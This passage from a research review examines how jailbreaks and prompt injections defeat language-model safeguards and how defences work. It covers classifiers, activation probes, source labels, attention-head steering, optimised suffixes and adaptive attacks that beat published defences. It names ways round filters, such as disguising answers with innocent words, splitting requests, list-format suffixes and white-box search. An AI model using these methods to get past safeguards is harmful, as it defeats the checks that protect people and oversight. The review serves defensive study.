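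This is strong evidence, but only about a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that focused on chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds that were not in its training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. However, those attempts were prepared in advance, and the human attackers did not test this version.

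The human test also provides little evidence about optimised suffixes, because the participants could only type prompts and couldn't run GCG on Claude or its classifiers. That is realistic for a company that keeps its weights private, but it doesn't show how well the classifiers would work against an attacker with white-box access.

### A cheaper version that reads activations

Further testing showed that harmful output doesn't always give an attack away. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks against a later system with the same two-classifier design. They took an average of 27 hours to find. Some attacks scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words. The output classifier didn't have access to the prompt,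 so it couldn't decode these answers.

Attacks that rely on disguise make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The loss differed so much between the two that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It worked better but needed 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced. To bring the cost down, Anthropic put a small classifier in front to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the latest version, the front stage is a linear probe on the activations of the model itself:

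$$z_t = v^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the model's internal vectors at token $t$ from all layers, and $v$ and $b$ are learned in training. Since the model has already computed these vectors, the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that, for a typical open model, it takes around 20,000 times fewer operations per token than even a small separate classifier.

The probe has to judge an exchange before it is complete, but its training labels say only whether the whole exchange is harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to distrust innocent openings that happen to precede harmful endings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and weight each position in the training loss by

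$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_s)}$$

If an exchange had only two positions, with average scores of −2 and 3, the weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe can give the opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it flags the harmful part later. A false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a high weight and a large penalty.

When the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works well partly because the probe and the separate model make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

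| System | Compute, relative to two classifiers | Serious breaches / attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier in front | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe in front | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

A serious breach is an attack that got good answers to more than five of the eight questions in this test. The version with the probe faced about 1,736 hours of attacks. The large fall in compute is beyond doubt, but the gain in security is less certain. At the two-classifier system's rate of breaches, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 breaches, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The rewards and questions also changed between tests. Expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks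 for the version with the small classifier in front, using considerable effort and automated tools.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier study, but their own two-classifier system refused only 0.073%. The version with the probe refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

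Anthropic's newest published filter reads activations, as the research detectors do, and the dispute over whether defences should use the model's internals is narrower than it was in 2023. But its probe uses no theory of how triggers work. It learns from examples which activations accompany harmful content, and Anthropic could have built it without knowing anything about hijacking or the refusal direction.

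### Filters at the leading laboratories in 2026

Other developers use similar filters. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that looks for a dangerous topic, such as biology, and passes anything it flags to a second classifier that uses more compute.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has measured the effect of such safeguards. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better protected one. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

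In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) reports how long it takes to jailbreak models. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. One would expect this gap if developers concentrate their strongest filters on a few catastrophic dangers, and it means that a universal trigger for ordinary harmful requests may meet much weaker defences. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort.

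By May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Outside testing may also have become harder to arrange. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that the institute would not get access to either company's new models.

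Anthropic now treats the quality of its filters as a condition for releasing models. Its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and on how they test them. He wrote that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that Anthropic thinks more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause is separate from the delay in training the next model, which he also announced in the essay.

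The decision supports both sides of the argument. Anthropic, a leading laboratory, relies on filters enough to hold back products until the filters are ready, and it has not announced that it relies on any defence built on an explanation of triggers. But nearly two years after the first Constitutional Classifiers, it does not consider its filters good enough for its newest models. More capable models need better filters, because a single successful jailbreak of one can cause more harm.

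### Labelling where each token comes from

When an attacker may have hidden a trigger in a web page or document that an AI agent reads, the provider can base a defence on where the text came from. This is simpler than filtering, which depends on what the text means.

The defence in *Origin Is All You Need* gives every token one of four labels: 0 for the developer's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user's messages and other trusted text, and 3 for untrusted text. The model adds a learned vector for the label to each token's input. It also adds a number that depends on the two labels to the attention score between any two tokens $i$ and $j$:

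$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors from which attention normally computes the score, $d$ is the number of entries in each, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the labels. Before the final stage of training, $B$ is strongly negative where the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones, and zero everywhere else. A value of −10, for example, would divide the relative weight of an untrusted token by about 22,000. Like hijacking suppression, the defence weakens attention, but it chooses the tokens by their source.

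The GCG attack on this defence searched for universal triggers, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 50.71% on the original Llama 3 8B and 1.44% on the defended version. For NeuExe, another gradient-based attack, ASR fell from 48.44% to 1.56% (the study's text gives slightly different figures, 47.81% and 0.87%). Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without labels, reduced ASR to 3.19% for GCG but only to 19.69% for NeuExe, so the labels helped most against NeuExe.

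Another test shows that the attention term provides most of the protection. When the researchers set $B$ to zero in the trained Llama model, 68% to 90% of ordinary injected instructions succeeded across four sets of tests, far more than on the original model. The trained model had evidently learned to rely on $B$ and had no other protection.

The tests make the problem look easier than it is. In the training data, the injected instruction was labelled untrusted, but the document around it was labelled trusted. Real software can rarely identify which sentence of a web page an attacker wrote, so it would have to label the whole page as untrusted. The model would then largely ignore the page that the user asked it to read. The researchers acknowledge that the defence suppresses legitimate untrusted text just as strongly, and suggest finer labels. They measured utility with ordinary instructions,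 so the results don't show how well the model can still use an untrusted document.

Labels can't help when the user is the attacker, because the request and the suffix have the same label. If the provider labelled users as untrusted, the model would ignore honest users as well. In the study, labels reduced the success rate of jailbreak prompts from as much as 41% to 0% on three models, but the researchers had placed those prompts in the untrusted text, where a user's own message would never be.

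### Layers around an open-weight model

Operators of an open model can build defences around it using the model itself, without training anything. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) combines an input layer with an output layer. The input layer puts delimiters around the user's message, tells the model to treat the enclosed text as data, and adds a reminder of its safety obligations. The output layer gives the finished answer back to the same model, without the preceding conversation, and asks whether it is harmful. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, the user gets a refusal instead.

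They tested the defence on 300 harmful requests, first using one fixed prompt for each and then using an attacker model that could rewrite its prompt up to ten times. They measured false refusals on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| (%) | Qwen2.5 7B: ASR, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5 7B: ASR, ten attempts | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless refused | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR, fixed prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless refused |
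|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0 | 74.3 | 9.6 | 21.7 | 47.7 | 8.0 |
| Reminder only | 23.3 | 60.3 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
| Delimiters only | 20.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| Both, plus output check | 9.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 25.6 |

The full defence did best on both models. On Qwen, it cut successful attacks by a factor of 3.5 in the fixed test, but only 1.7 when the attacker could try again. On Llama, the fixed test showed no clear difference between the reminder and the delimiters, although the delimiters were about twice as easy to beat.

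Most of the attacker's gain came from repetition. On a sample of 100 requests to the defended Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The observed 45% is about what one would expect from repeated attempts, given that some requests are harder than others.

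The output check contributed more than the reminder, the second input layer. With delimiters and the reminder but no output check, the fixed-prompt ASR on Qwen was 18.3%, only two points lower than with delimiters alone. Adding the check lowered it to 9.7%. The check also caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. This supports the argument that judging the model's output is better than instructing the model about its input, at least if the model can recognise its own harmful answers.

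An earlier version of the defence protected only prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's probe has a similar role, since it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. Any attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches that classifier.

Bayoumi and colleagues did not test optimised suffixes, because their attacker wrote readable prompts and could not see the model's weights. The output check runs on the same public model that it protects, so a white-box attacker can download the whole system, search for a prompt that gets past both layers, and send it to the operator. Anthropic's attackers could not do this, because both the model and its filters are private.

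Outer layers, like the defences that act while the model runs, offer no protection when someone runs a downloaded copy of the model without them. Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times as easy to compromise as closed ones.

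## Whether the explained mechanism is the right target

Defences that suppress the mechanism, train the model against it or look for its traces assume that triggers need the mechanism and that harmless prompts don't use it. Filters on the model's answers don't depend on these assumptions. A defence aimed at the mechanism will miss any trigger that doesn't need it, and will damage ordinary use if harmless prompts use it too.

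How safe these assumptions are depends on which part of the mechanism a defence targets. Hijacking at the template tokens happens early in the causal chain, and the refusal component is lost later. A trigger could stop the model from refusing without this hijacking.

### Triggers in front of the request

Nearly all the evidence for hijacking comes from suffixes. *Beyond Suffixes* compared GCG in its usual form with a version that builds prefixes, on 100 harmful requests and five open models with about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The study also tested each string at the other end of the request and counted how often it worked in at least one of the two positions.

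| ASR (%) | Built as prefix, used as prefix | Built as prefix, either position | Built as suffix, used as suffix | Built as suffix, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 60 | 61 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral | 71 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama 2 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Vicuna | 83 | 99 | 91 | 97 |

Neither prefixes nor suffixes are better overall. With 100 requests per test, the 23-point advantage of suffixes on Mistral is too large to be chance. The 15-point advantage of prefixes on Qwen is less certain, and the other gaps could be noise.

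An attacker can move a string without a new search. On Vicuna, 17 strings built as prefixes failed in that position, but 16 of them worked at the end of the request. Strings built as suffixes on Llama 2 succeeded against Vicuna 24% of the time, and 73% when the attacker could try both positions. However, any second attempt raises the success rate, and Vicuna is so easy to attack that some of the gain may come from putting any odd text in the new position. The study had no control with random strings to test this.

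The researchers then measured how much the reply's tokens attended to each part of the prompt. In successful suffix attacks, the later layers attended more to the suffix than to the request. In successful prefix attacks, most layers attended more to the request, and only some early layers attended more to the prefix. A trigger can therefore work without drawing more attention than the request in most layers.

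However, the measurement in *Beyond Suffixes* doesn't test hijacking directly. The paper measured attention from the reply, but Ben-Tov and colleagues found the critical step at the template tokens, before the reply starts. The paper also measured attention weights, which can be large for tokens that contribute almost nothing.

Unlike a suffix, a prefix can also change the vectors that the model computes for the request's own words. The template tokens may then attend to the request as usual and collect altered information. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), and the request alone would contribute (3, 2) to attention's output at the last template token. A prefix changes the request's contribution to (0.5, 2):

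| Token group | Contribution | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.13 |
| Request | (0.5, 2) | 0.65 |
| Other tokens | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.22 |
| Total | (1, 3) | 1.00 |

The prefix has removed 2.5 units of refusal from the request's contribution, but its own dominance score is only 0.13 because the score attributes each contribution to the token that delivers it, even if another token changed it earlier.

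The knockout and patching experiments still show that GCG suffixes work by hijacking, but given the prefix results, we can't assume every trigger does. Prefixes may well suppress refusal in another way, since many other kinds of jailbreak lower the refusal component. *Beyond Suffixes* suggests measuring refusal directions alongside attention but doesn't do so. It also builds each string for a single request, so it doesn't show how universal a prefix can be.

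For a defender, the gap matters most with hijacking suppression. The method weakens the strongest attention from the whole user message, so it would still act on a prompt with a prefix. But in that case it would probably weaken the request's contribution, including any signs of harm that the prefix had left intact. It is unknown whether that would help or hurt. Training that simulates the loss of the refusal component should be less affected, because it makes no assumption about how the trigger causes the loss.

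Jailbreaks differ in how strongly they hijack, even when they all sit at the end of a prompt. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests, including random text, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak with insistent demands for cooperation. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others. If the hand-written jailbreak also gets answers, it does so with much less hijacking. When the researchers began the reply with words of agreement, blocking the path to the template tokens stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes, but a sizeable minority still worked without that path.

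### Heads that attacks silence

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* looked for the route to lost refusal in individual attention heads. The researchers studied Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B as follows:

1. They ran about 10,000 jailbreak prompts of several kinds, including GCG suffixes, and kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. This left only 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.
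2. They computed the refusal direction in a middle layer and traced it back through the earlier layers, which gave the direction in which each head's output adds to refusal.
3. They scored each head by how far its output at the end of the prompt lay along its direction, for harmless prompts, refused requests and successful jailbreaks.
4. They compared the distributions of these scores.

To compare two distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$, they computed the overlap coefficient:

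$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\, dx$$

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. If a head's scores are spread evenly from 2 to 4 on refused requests and from 1 to 3 on jailbreaks, the overlap is 0.5. The researchers treated anything below 0.5 as a real difference.

Of the 416 heads examined in Llama 3, 21 were silenced, meaning they contributed less to refusal under attack than on the plain request, and 17 contributed more. Another 80 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts and hardly changed under attack. The silenced heads were mostly in layers 0 to 3, and the heads that contributed more were in layers 5 to 12. Llama 2 had a similar pattern, with 20 silenced heads and 19 that contributed more. The exact counts mean little because they depend heavily on the cut-off. Llama 3 has 7 silenced heads at a cut-off of 0.4,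 21 at 0.5 and 45 at 0.6.

To test whether silencing these heads makes the model comply, the researchers pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal on harmful requests that contained no jailbreak.

| ASR (%) on plain harmful requests | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| 8 silenced heads pushed | 95.0 | 81.6 |
| All silenced heads pushed | 99.5 | 83.7 |
| Same number of random heads pushed | 4.0 | 10.2 |

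Changing eight heads is therefore enough to make these models comply. On Llama 3 70B, changing eight heads had almost no effect, but changing 40 heads raised the attack success rate from about 6% to 97%. The larger model seems to spread refusal over more heads, though only 40 successful jailbreaks were available for finding those heads.

The random heads are a weak control because most heads probably have little to do with refusal. A stricter control would be to push early heads that respond to harm but that attacks don't affect. If pushing those heads worked just as well, we would learn that refusal is fragile in general, but little about what attacks do.

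The experiment does not show that real attacks depend on these heads, either. The researchers call the route sufficient and allow that there may be others. To show that it is necessary, one would have to restore the silenced heads to their normal outputs during a successful attack and check whether the model refuses again. The study also pooled several kinds of attack, so a route typical of the mixture might be rare among GCG suffixes.

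### What the active heads respond to

The heads that stay active during attacks look like a better target for a defender. Suppressing these heads during successful attacks reduced refusal-related activity in later layers by 18% on Llama 2 and 14% on Llama 3, so most of the activity that remains during an attack comes from other sources.

The researchers interpret this activity as the model's surviving representation of harm, but their breakdown by token makes that less clear. On average, the words of the harmful request contributed almost nothing to either group of heads. The attack's added text contributed about −1.5 standard deviations to the silenced heads and +1.5 to the active ones, measured against harmless prompts. The second group's activity therefore comes mostly from the attack text. These heads may be responding to text that looks like a jailbreak, in which case a harmless request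 wrapped in the same text should activate them too. JBShield had this problem on two models, where it flagged most of these harmless prompts.

The study's detector uses a wider set of heads and needs no training beyond choosing its settings. On Llama 3 8B, it averaged 0.888 across ten test sets, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful text. But it also flagged 58% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. That is fewer than the two other training-free methods in the comparison flagged, and fewer than the 67% that Llama 3 itself refused, but still far too many for a provider that would refuse every flagged prompt.

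### Different attacks, different causes?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) suggests that protecting the same few attention heads would not be enough to stop every attack. For each prompt, the researchers picked the eight heads with the most influence on Llama 2's safety behaviour. Jailbreaks consistently lowered the combined influence of these heads, but different attacks weakened different ones.

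Probes also tended to carry over poorly to new kinds of attack. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes on nine kinds of attack to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed, then tested them on a tenth kind. Accuracy averaged below 70% on most models and was often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which the probes carried over better.

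These results seem to conflict with the steering experiments of Ball and colleagues, in which a vector from one kind of jailbreak stopped most of the others, but both are possible if attacks start in different ways and end by lowering the same refusal component. The two methods also measure different things. A probe learns whatever separates successful attacks from failed ones in its training data, which may be incidental to how the attacks work. Steering does test causes, but a strong enough push towards refusal might stop a jailbreak regardless of what made it work.

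*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) looks for a separate explanation of each successful jailbreak prompt. Its method, LOCA, searches for the smallest set of changes inside the model that makes it refuse again. The changes have to be interpretable, so LOCA uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's vectors down into a large number of directions, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.

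Each change affects one token and one concept. Let $h$ be the token's vector in the jailbreak prompt, $h_o$ the vector of a matched token in the plain request that the model refused, and $v$ the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. LOCA replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v + (v^{\top}h_o)\,v$$

If $v$ is (1, 0), $h$ is (1, 5) and $h_o$ is (5, 2), the result is (5, 5). The token now has as much of the concept as it did in the plain request, and everything else about it is unchanged.

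Trying every combination of token and concept would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each from the model's gradients:

$$d(i, v) = \Big[\nabla_{h_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p)^{\top} v\Big]\,\Big[(h_o - h_i)^{\top} v\Big]$$

Here $p_o$ is the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the plain request, $p$ is the same for the jailbreak, and KL measures how far apart they are. LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, recomputes the estimates, and repeats. Two earlier methods ranked all the changes once, using gradients averaged over tokens, and usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes.

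On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed six to eight changes on average. On three other models, it needed about 9 to 12, in later layers. Kumar and Ahuja also recorded where in the prompt Llama's changes fell. In layer 3 they were mostly in the user's message, in layer 7 they were evenly mixed, and by layer 15 most were at the template tokens. This fits the view that, across a much broader mixture of attacks than GCG, the model gathers the information for its decision at the template tokens. So a defence at those tokens in the middle layers may also cover attacks that don't hijack them as GCG does.

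In their worked example, a readable jailbreak had made Llama comply with a request about illegal weapons. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened, at a template token, a concept normally active after harmful requests. The other weakened, at a punctuation mark in the jailbreak, a concept associated with requests for code. So this jailbreak seems to have worked partly by making the prompt resemble a programming task, which measuring the refusal direction alone would not reveal.

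In layer 3, the same prompt needed five changes, and they were much harder to interpret. The last one strengthened a concept that is most active on harmless questions, yet it restored refusal. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that concept.

LOCA's search may also find changes that cause refusal but have little to do with why the jailbreak succeeded, because it picks the best few from a very large number of candidates. In the example, the prompt had more than 670 tokens and the autoencoder had more than 125,000 concepts, which makes over 80 million possible changes at each step. Matching the tokens of the two prompts at random worked as well as matching them by position or similarity. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most words of a refused request carry much the same safety information. If so, some of LOCA's changes may only be restoring a general signal of harm.

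The measure of success is also a problem, because LOCA counts refusal as restored when the first token of the reply matches that of the original refusal. In 10% of Llama's pairs, the reply to the successful jailbreak already began with the same word as the refusal, often "I". When Kumar and Ahuja checked 50 of Llama's full replies with an automated grader, LOCA still did better than the other two methods.

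Kumar and Ahuja built LOCA because they expected the causes to differ from prompt to prompt, but they don't report how much the explanations of different prompts overlap. Little overlap would be hard to interpret, because a prompt may have several small sets of changes that would each restore refusal, and LOCA finds only one. One could look for other sets by running the search again on the same prompt without the concepts it chose the first time. Differences between the explanations of two prompts would suggest different causes only if they were larger than the differences between two explanations of the same prompt.

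### Harmless formats that disable refusal

The main challenge to the idea that only triggers use the mechanism comes from *Unleashing the Unseen*, in which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built suffixes for a purpose unrelated to harm. They had a model answer 1,000 harmless questions either as poems or point by point, then searched for a single suffix that would make the model answer any question in that format. They made some suffixes from real tokens and others from arbitrary input vectors that no user could type.

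| | Llama 2: harmless answers in the format (%) | Llama 2: ASR (%) | Mistral: harmless answers in the format (%) | Mistral: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, text suffix | 88.4 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 66.8 |
| Point by point, text suffix | 87.0 | 67.8 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Poem, vector suffix | 96.4 | 3.8 | 94.4 | 89.0 |
| Point by point, vector suffix | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

On Llama 2, the two text suffixes imposed their formats almost equally well. But the point-by-point suffix made the model comply with two thirds of 520 harmful requests, while the poem suffix did not make it comply with any.

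Zhao and colleagues use results like these to argue that ordinary features of text can override safety. Their argument has four steps:

1. A suffix can carry an ordinary feature, such as a format, that appears in the replies to almost any request.
2. Some of these features are strong enough to dominate the model's behaviour, and its safety training with it.
3. Suffixes from jailbreak searches can contain such features.
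4. A model probably has many of them, so existing defences are likely to be inadequate.

The table supports the first step well. For the second step, Zhao and colleagues took the model's final vector for a request with a suffix and compared it with its vectors for the request alone and the suffix alone. A correlation of 1 means that the entries of the two vectors rise and fall together exactly.

| Suffix | Correlation with request alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
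|---|---|---|
| 20 exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Poem | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GCG, one suffix per request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Point by point | 0.47 | 0.78 |

By this measure, the point-by-point suffix outweighs the request about as much as GCG suffixes do, while the request still outweighs the poem suffix. But the figures for both formats come from the vector suffixes, so they may not hold for the text suffix that reached 67.8%.

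The correlation may also have a simpler cause. The model computes the first token of its reply from this final vector, so a suffix that makes every reply start with "1." will produce similar vectors with any request, or with none. The correlation with the suffix alone would then be high even if the suffix did nothing beyond fixing the first token.

The opening could also explain the high ASR. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Few refusals begin with a list number, so a suffix that makes the reply start with one gets the model past the point where it would usually refuse. A poem, by contrast, can open in many ways, including with a refusal in verse. If so, the point-by-point suffix exploits a gap in Llama 2's safety training, which a developer could close by training the model to refuse even after the first few words. One could test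 this by starting Llama 2's replies with a list number, without any suffix, and seeing how close the ASR comes to 67.8%.

Fine-tuning experiments provide some support for the second step without using a suffix. After training on 1,000 harmless point-by-point answers, GPT-4o complied with 72.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after training on poems and 0.5% after training on assorted harmless answers. On Llama 2, the figures were 80.4%, 14.2% and 20.2%. So the connection between this format and compliance is a property of the models and doesn't depend on gibberish. But a model that has learned to start every reply with a list number would also skip its usual refusal, so the results fit both explanations.

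For the third step, Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. On Llama 2, their best text suffix had an ASR of 77.8%, about the same as the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes (76.7%). A text suffix with that same ASR turned 78.6% of harmless answers into bullet points, even though the requests didn't specify a format. Two vector suffixes made more than half of harmless answers repetitive or similar to a BASIC program, and both had an ASR of about 90%.

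These striking examples were selected. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that not every suffix produced a recognisable style, and they don't say how many did. They also searched for suffixes that would reproduce whole answers, so a suffix could pick up whatever style those answers shared. GCG usually targets only a few opening words, which leaves less style to copy. The third step therefore holds for some suffixes, and its relevance to GCG is uncertain.

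The fourth step is a reasonable guess that follows from the others. It would count against a defence that targets the mechanism only if ordinary formatting instructions affect the reply through the same strong contributions that hijacking suppression weakens. Zhao and colleagues don't argue for that premise, but if it is true, suppressing triggers would also make models worse at following such instructions.

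### What suppression costs ordinary prompts

Hijacking suppression lowers scores by at most 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.0 on MMLU, which counts against that premise. If ordinary instructions depended heavily on the contributions that the method weakens, the losses would probably be larger.

The dominance measurements are consistent with this. GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as plain formatting instructions, among other suffixes. They still stood out when Ben-Tov and colleagues compared them with the most dominant endings of harmless AlpacaEval prompts. So ordinary instructions seem to use the same path to the template tokens, as they must if they come at the end of the message, but they don't dominate it as much.

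The optimised format suffixes may differ from an ordinary request for a list. The search pushes the format as hard as possible, which may produce strong hijacking. If so, suppression could stop the suffix without affecting the plain request. Nobody has tried hijacking suppression on these suffixes, and the test would be informative and take little effort.

However, the utility tests are too coarse to rule out damage to formatting. MMLU answers are single letters. AlpacaEval rates the general quality of an answer, and a good answer in the wrong format may lose little. Suppose one prompt in ten contains a formatting instruction, and suppression spoils a fifth of the answers to those prompts. The overall score would fall by only 2 points, nearly the whole loss that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured on Gemma2. A user who relies on such instructions, for example to get output that another program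 can read, would find the defence much worse than the average suggests.

Suppression changes what the model writes. Answers before and after suppression had a word-overlap score of 0.55 to 0.70, where 1 means identical text. Ben-Tov and colleagues regard this as a minimal change, and a different wording is often just as good. But we can't tell from the score whether the model harmlessly rephrased its answer or missed an instruction.

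A defence can harm a model in ways that general tests mostly miss. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues retrained a model to ignore a planted trigger, its score on a strict test of instruction-following fell about three times as far as its score on MMLU-Pro. Retraining is a different defence from suppression and can do damage that suppression avoids, but the result still shows that a test of knowledge is a poor substitute for a test of whether the model does what the user asked.

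### Experiments that would settle the matter

To find out whether all triggers need the mechanism, researchers could collect successful universal triggers of several kinds on one model, including prefixes and readable text, and try to stop each of them in three ways:

- Block attention from the trigger to the template tokens.
- Return the silenced heads to their normal outputs.
- Restore the refusal component to the value it has for the plain request.

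Each intervention, especially the one that restores the refusal component, would need a control that disturbs another part of the model by the same amount. If blocking attention stops adversarial suffixes but not prefixes, hijacking is the wrong target for a general defence. If returning the heads to normal stops both, the heads are a better target.

The collection should also include triggers from a search that keeps the dominance score within the range of ordinary prompts. A handful of universal triggers with ordinary dominance would prove that a trigger can be universal without strong hijacking. Finding none would be weaker evidence, but it could still put an upper bound on how common they are. If all 300 varied triggers in a collection stopped working once their paths were blocked, one could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of triggers like those in the collection were exceptions.

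To test whether only triggers use the mechanism, researchers would need harmless prompts that end in an instruction software can check, such as to write a numbered list, stay within a word limit or reply in French. They would measure the dominance of each instruction and count how often the model follows it, with and without hijacking suppression. As a control, they would weaken the same number of randomly chosen contributions. If suppression reduces compliance more than the control does, and the reduction is greatest for the most dominant instructions, ordinary instructions depend on the mechanism too. Reliably detecting a fall in compliance from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 prompts in each condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same prompts.

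## What evidence would show that a mitigation works

Publishing an explanation of how triggers work also helps attackers, so sceptics expect little from defences built on such explanations. Ben-Tov and colleagues, for example, used what they had learned about hijacking to raise the average universality of GCG suffixes from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. The gain on Qwen2.5 was small enough to be noise.

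The study used the same knowledge to build a defence and to improve the attack. On Gemma2, the defence cut the success rate by a factor of more than six, while the improved attack nearly doubled universality. The attacker gained more on Llama 3.1, where universality rose 4.5 times and the defence cut the success rate by a factor of only 2.5. But these figures come from separate tests, and the study doesn't report how well the improved suffixes work against the defence.

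Attackers also have the advantage of going second, because they can study a defence for as long as they like once it is deployed. JBShield held the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B to 0% until Derya and Sunar designed an attack targeting it.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known evidence for the sceptics is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. When they fitted their attacks to each defence, the ASR was above 90% for most of them.

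The defences were of four kinds:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by marking part of it with delimiters or repeating the user's request at the end.
- Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change the model through training.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a hidden test task.

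Nasr and colleagues tested eight of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading text that may contain hostile instructions. The table shows results for seven of these on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 Mini in the last column for comparison.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack (%) | ASR, adaptive attack (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | ASR, adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini (%) |
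|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73 | 69 |
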